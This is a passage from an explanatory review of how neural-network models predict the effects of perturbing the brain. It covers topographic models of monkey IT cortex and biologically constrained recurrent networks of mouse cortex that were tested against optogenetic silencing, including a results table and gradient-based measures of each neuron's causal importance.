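If selectivity correlates at 0.8 with the model's predictions and at 0.6 with the monkeys' shifts, controlling for selectivity reduces the model's correlation with the shifts from 0.53 to 0.10. The network would then add almost nothing to a prediction based on selectivity alone. If both correlations with selectivity are only 0.3, the model's correlation falls only to 0.48.

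The researchers ranked every sequence by a selectivity score, so they could calculate the partial correlation without testing another animal. The estimate would be rough, because detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 combinations. A new experiment should also include sites with low selectivity scores, because selectivity can't predict much if every site tested is highly selective.

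The network and the score might agree closely because every unit in the deepest layer counts towards the similarity that decides the model's choice. The model therefore has no equivalent of U2, the perfectly tuned unit that the readout ignored in the three-unit system. But DeAngelis and Newsome's results in MT suggest that the brain has readouts that ignore some well-tuned units. A model that compares whole patterns of activity would miss this unless the researchers also fitted its readout to the animal.

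The network has no notion of time either, so it can't predict effects that fade over a session as other areas compensate.

### Recurrent models of mouse cortex

Recurrent networks, in which units feed back on one another, can simulate how a perturbation spreads over time and between areas. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) fitted such networks to recordings, with each model unit representing one recorded neuron, and then tested them on perturbations not used in the fitting.

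They compared two kinds of network. In the generic kind, any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The constrained kind had three main restrictions based on biology. Its units fired discrete spikes, each unit either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them (Dale's law), and inhibitory units could connect only to units in their own area, because inhibitory neurons in the cortex rarely project further. A penalty during training also kept connections between areas sparse.

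The researchers first used simulated circuits whose connections they knew. Each circuit had two areas, A and B, that were both active on some trials and both quiet on others. In one circuit, A drove B but received no input from it, while in the other, the areas drove each other. The two circuits produced almost identical activity, so they were hard to tell apart from recordings alone, but silencing B would show whether A depends on it.

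The main test used recordings from mice that had learned to lick after a touch to one whisker. The model had 1,500 units across six cortical areas and a readout that produced jaw movements. In separate sessions, experimenters had used light to silence one area at a time at different stages of the trial, and measured how often the mice licked.

| Data | Network | Mismatch with ordinary activity | Average error in predicted effect of perturbation on response rate |
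|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated circuits | generic | 0.16–0.17 | 48.5 points |
| Simulated circuits | constrained | 0.18–0.19 | 7 points |
| Mice | generic | 0.62 | 21 points |
| Mice | constrained | 0.76 | 16 points |

In both cases the generic network fitted ordinary activity better but predicted the effects of perturbations worse, so choosing between the models by their fit to recordings would have been misleading. The difference in mice was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.014).

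The monkey study shows why the same caution applies to models of IT. Mehrer and colleagues also trained a matching network without the spatial loss. It predicted one monkey's neural responses about as well as the topographic networks did, explaining 27% of the variance in one session. But its units have no meaningful neighbours, so there is no sensible way to simulate a local current in it. Predicting responses tests a model's tuning, and two models with the same tuning can differ in the properties that determine what a perturbation does.

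Sourmpis and colleagues removed the biological restrictions one at a time. Dale's law and local inhibition mattered most, both in the simulated circuits and in the mice. Dropping Dale's law raised the mismatch on perturbed trials from 0.25 to 0.86 in one simulated circuit and from 0.28 to 2.21 in the other. Spikes helped slightly at most, and the sparsity penalty did not consistently help.

This makes sense because the experimenters silenced an area by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons. In a generic network, a unit that represents an inhibitory neuron may have learned to excite some of its targets, so driving it can have the opposite effect from the one in the brain. Even if all its connections are inhibitory, a unit that projects to other areas will also silence its targets in areas that the light did not reach. Neither error necessarily shows up in ordinary activity, because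 other connections can compensate.

Which restrictions help may depend on the method of perturbation, since the helpful ones concern cell types and the light targeted a cell type. Modeling spikes might matter more when a few cells are stimulated with precise timing, as the researchers suggest.

The constrained model predicted the effects of silencing well in the primary sensory cortex for the whiskers, a frontal motor area called ALM, and the primary motor cortex for the tongue and jaw, but it underestimated the effects in the other three areas. The average error of 16 points is still large, and it would be easier to judge if compared with the error of a model that always predicts no change. The experimenters also recorded only behaviour during these perturbations, so the model could have predicted the right behaviour through the wrong sequence of neural events.

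A fitted network of this kind also gives a measure of each neuron's causal importance that doesn't depend on its preference. For small perturbations, the change in movement Y is approximately

$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i,t} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial u_i^t}\,\Delta u_i^t$$

where Δu is the current that the light induces in neuron i at time t. The derivative, or gradient, takes the place of the readout weight and includes every indirect route through other neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues picked the 20 neurons with the highest gradients and stimulated them in the model, which increased the jaw movement. Stimulating the 20 with the lowest gradients reduced it.

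They have tried this only in simulation, with a fitted network in place of the mouse. Researchers could use the same network to measure how closely gradients follow selectivity across all 1,500 units, a comparison that physiologists can't make one neuron at a time. The result would apply to mice only as far as the network's gradients match those of the real circuit, and so far the evidence for that match comes from silencing whole areas.
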